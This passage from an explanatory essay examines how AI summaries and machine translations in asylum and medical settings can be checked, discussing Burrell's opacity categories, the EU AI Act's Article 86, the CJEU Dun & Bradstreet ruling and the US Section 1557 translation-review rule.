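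The translation could be checked without knowing how ChatGPT had chosen its words, because there was an Arabic original, a daughter who could read both languages had compared the two, and the witness was available for questions. The daughter was not an independent translator, but the Home Office could have asked for one. Claimants have none of these means of checking the Home Office's summaries. Even in this case the check depended partly on luck, since the judge might never have asked about AI without the stray sentence.

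### Which complaints need a model that people can explain

Burrell's distinction between secrecy, lack of expertise and the nature of the model helps to sort the complaints about the asylum tools.

| Complaint | Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants do not know about the summary | Secrecy | Tell them and give them a copy |
| Outsiders cannot see the prompt or the full assessments | Secrecy | Publish them |
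| Claimants could not judge technical documents if they had them | Lack of expertise | Legal advice and independent auditors |
| Officials cannot trace a statement to the transcript | A design choice | Add references |
| Nobody knows how often important facts are missing | Too little checking | Compare a random sample with the transcripts |
| Nobody can say why the model left out an arrest | The nature of the model | Interpretability |

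Disclosure would help the woman with two arrests most, provided she received the summary before the decision and in a language she could read. References would help less, because the sentence about her first arrest would link to the right page but nothing would point to the second arrest. An official could find the omission by comparing the whole summary with the whole transcript, but if that took more than 23 minutes, the tool would no longer save time. The claimant knows what she said, so she could probably find the omission faster than anyone else.

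An audit would show how common such gaps are, and the Home Office could publish it without revealing anything about individual claimants. Auditors could also test for discrimination by changing a claimant's sex or nationality in a transcript and comparing the summaries. The pilots were too small to test for differences between all groups.

Only the question of why the model dropped the arrest requires an explanation of the model, and she doesn't need that answer to correct her record. It would be more useful to the developers, who want to prevent similar omissions, and to a court deciding whether a pattern of omissions resulted from discrimination. Even then, tests with altered transcripts might be enough.

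### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not bind the Home Office, but it classes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk. An authority that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Under Article 86, a person whom such a decision seriously harms can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

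An authority could satisfy this right by explaining that the official read an AI summary of the interview and refused the claim because the summary mentioned only one arrest. It would not have to explain why the model left out the other. The explanation it gave would be enough for the woman in the example, because she could see the mistake and correct it.

The Act also contains an exemption that could remove the right altogether. A system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, give examples such as software for indexing, searching and processing text in files, and the translation of initial documents. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

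The better argument is that an interview summary is more than preparatory, because it selects the facts on which the decision depends. In an answer of 13 April 2026, Norris said that AI in asylum work provides information that "further informs outcomes". A supplier could still argue that the summary is preparatory because an official reads the transcript afterwards. Translation fits the recital more closely, but the Palestinian worker's "good morning" shows how much damage one mistranslated phrase can do. If a translated letter is the main evidence for a claim, it is hard to call the translation merely preparatory.

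The rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not itself postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the definition of those is postponed, so people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it. Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, began in August 2026, but they do not help an asylum claimant, who never interacts with the summariser.

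### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak.

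The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

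The court did not accept secrecy as a complete answer, and it recognised that full disclosure can still leave a person unable to understand the decision. Its suggestion suits a credit score, since the agency can change the income figure and run the calculation again. A company using a language model should likewise change the input and run the model again, because models often give wrong answers when asked what would have changed their output.

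The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A claimant might argue the same about a summary, but that would be harder to win, because a summary does not recommend an outcome. British courts may consider these rulings but do not have to follow them. British law also reserves its special safeguards for decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the Home Office's insistence that officials decide has legal consequences too.

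### The American rule on medical translations

American health law takes a different approach and regulates the checking of the output. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including discrimination against people with limited English. A 2024 regulation under that section requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of these situations:

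- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the ruling did not concern translation, and the requirement was still in force in late 2026.

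A hospital can comply with the rule without knowing how its translation system works. A qualified translator would notice that "Hold the kidney medicine" had become an instruction to keep taking it, and could correct it before the patient went home. The rule helps less when a hospital cannot find a Somali translator at midnight, because the hospital cannot lawfully hand over an unreviewed machine translation when accuracy is essential.

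Patients can complain to the health department's Office for Civil Rights if a hospital skips the review. But the regulation does not require the hospital to tell patients that a machine translated their instructions, so those who receive an unreviewed translation may not know they have grounds to complain.
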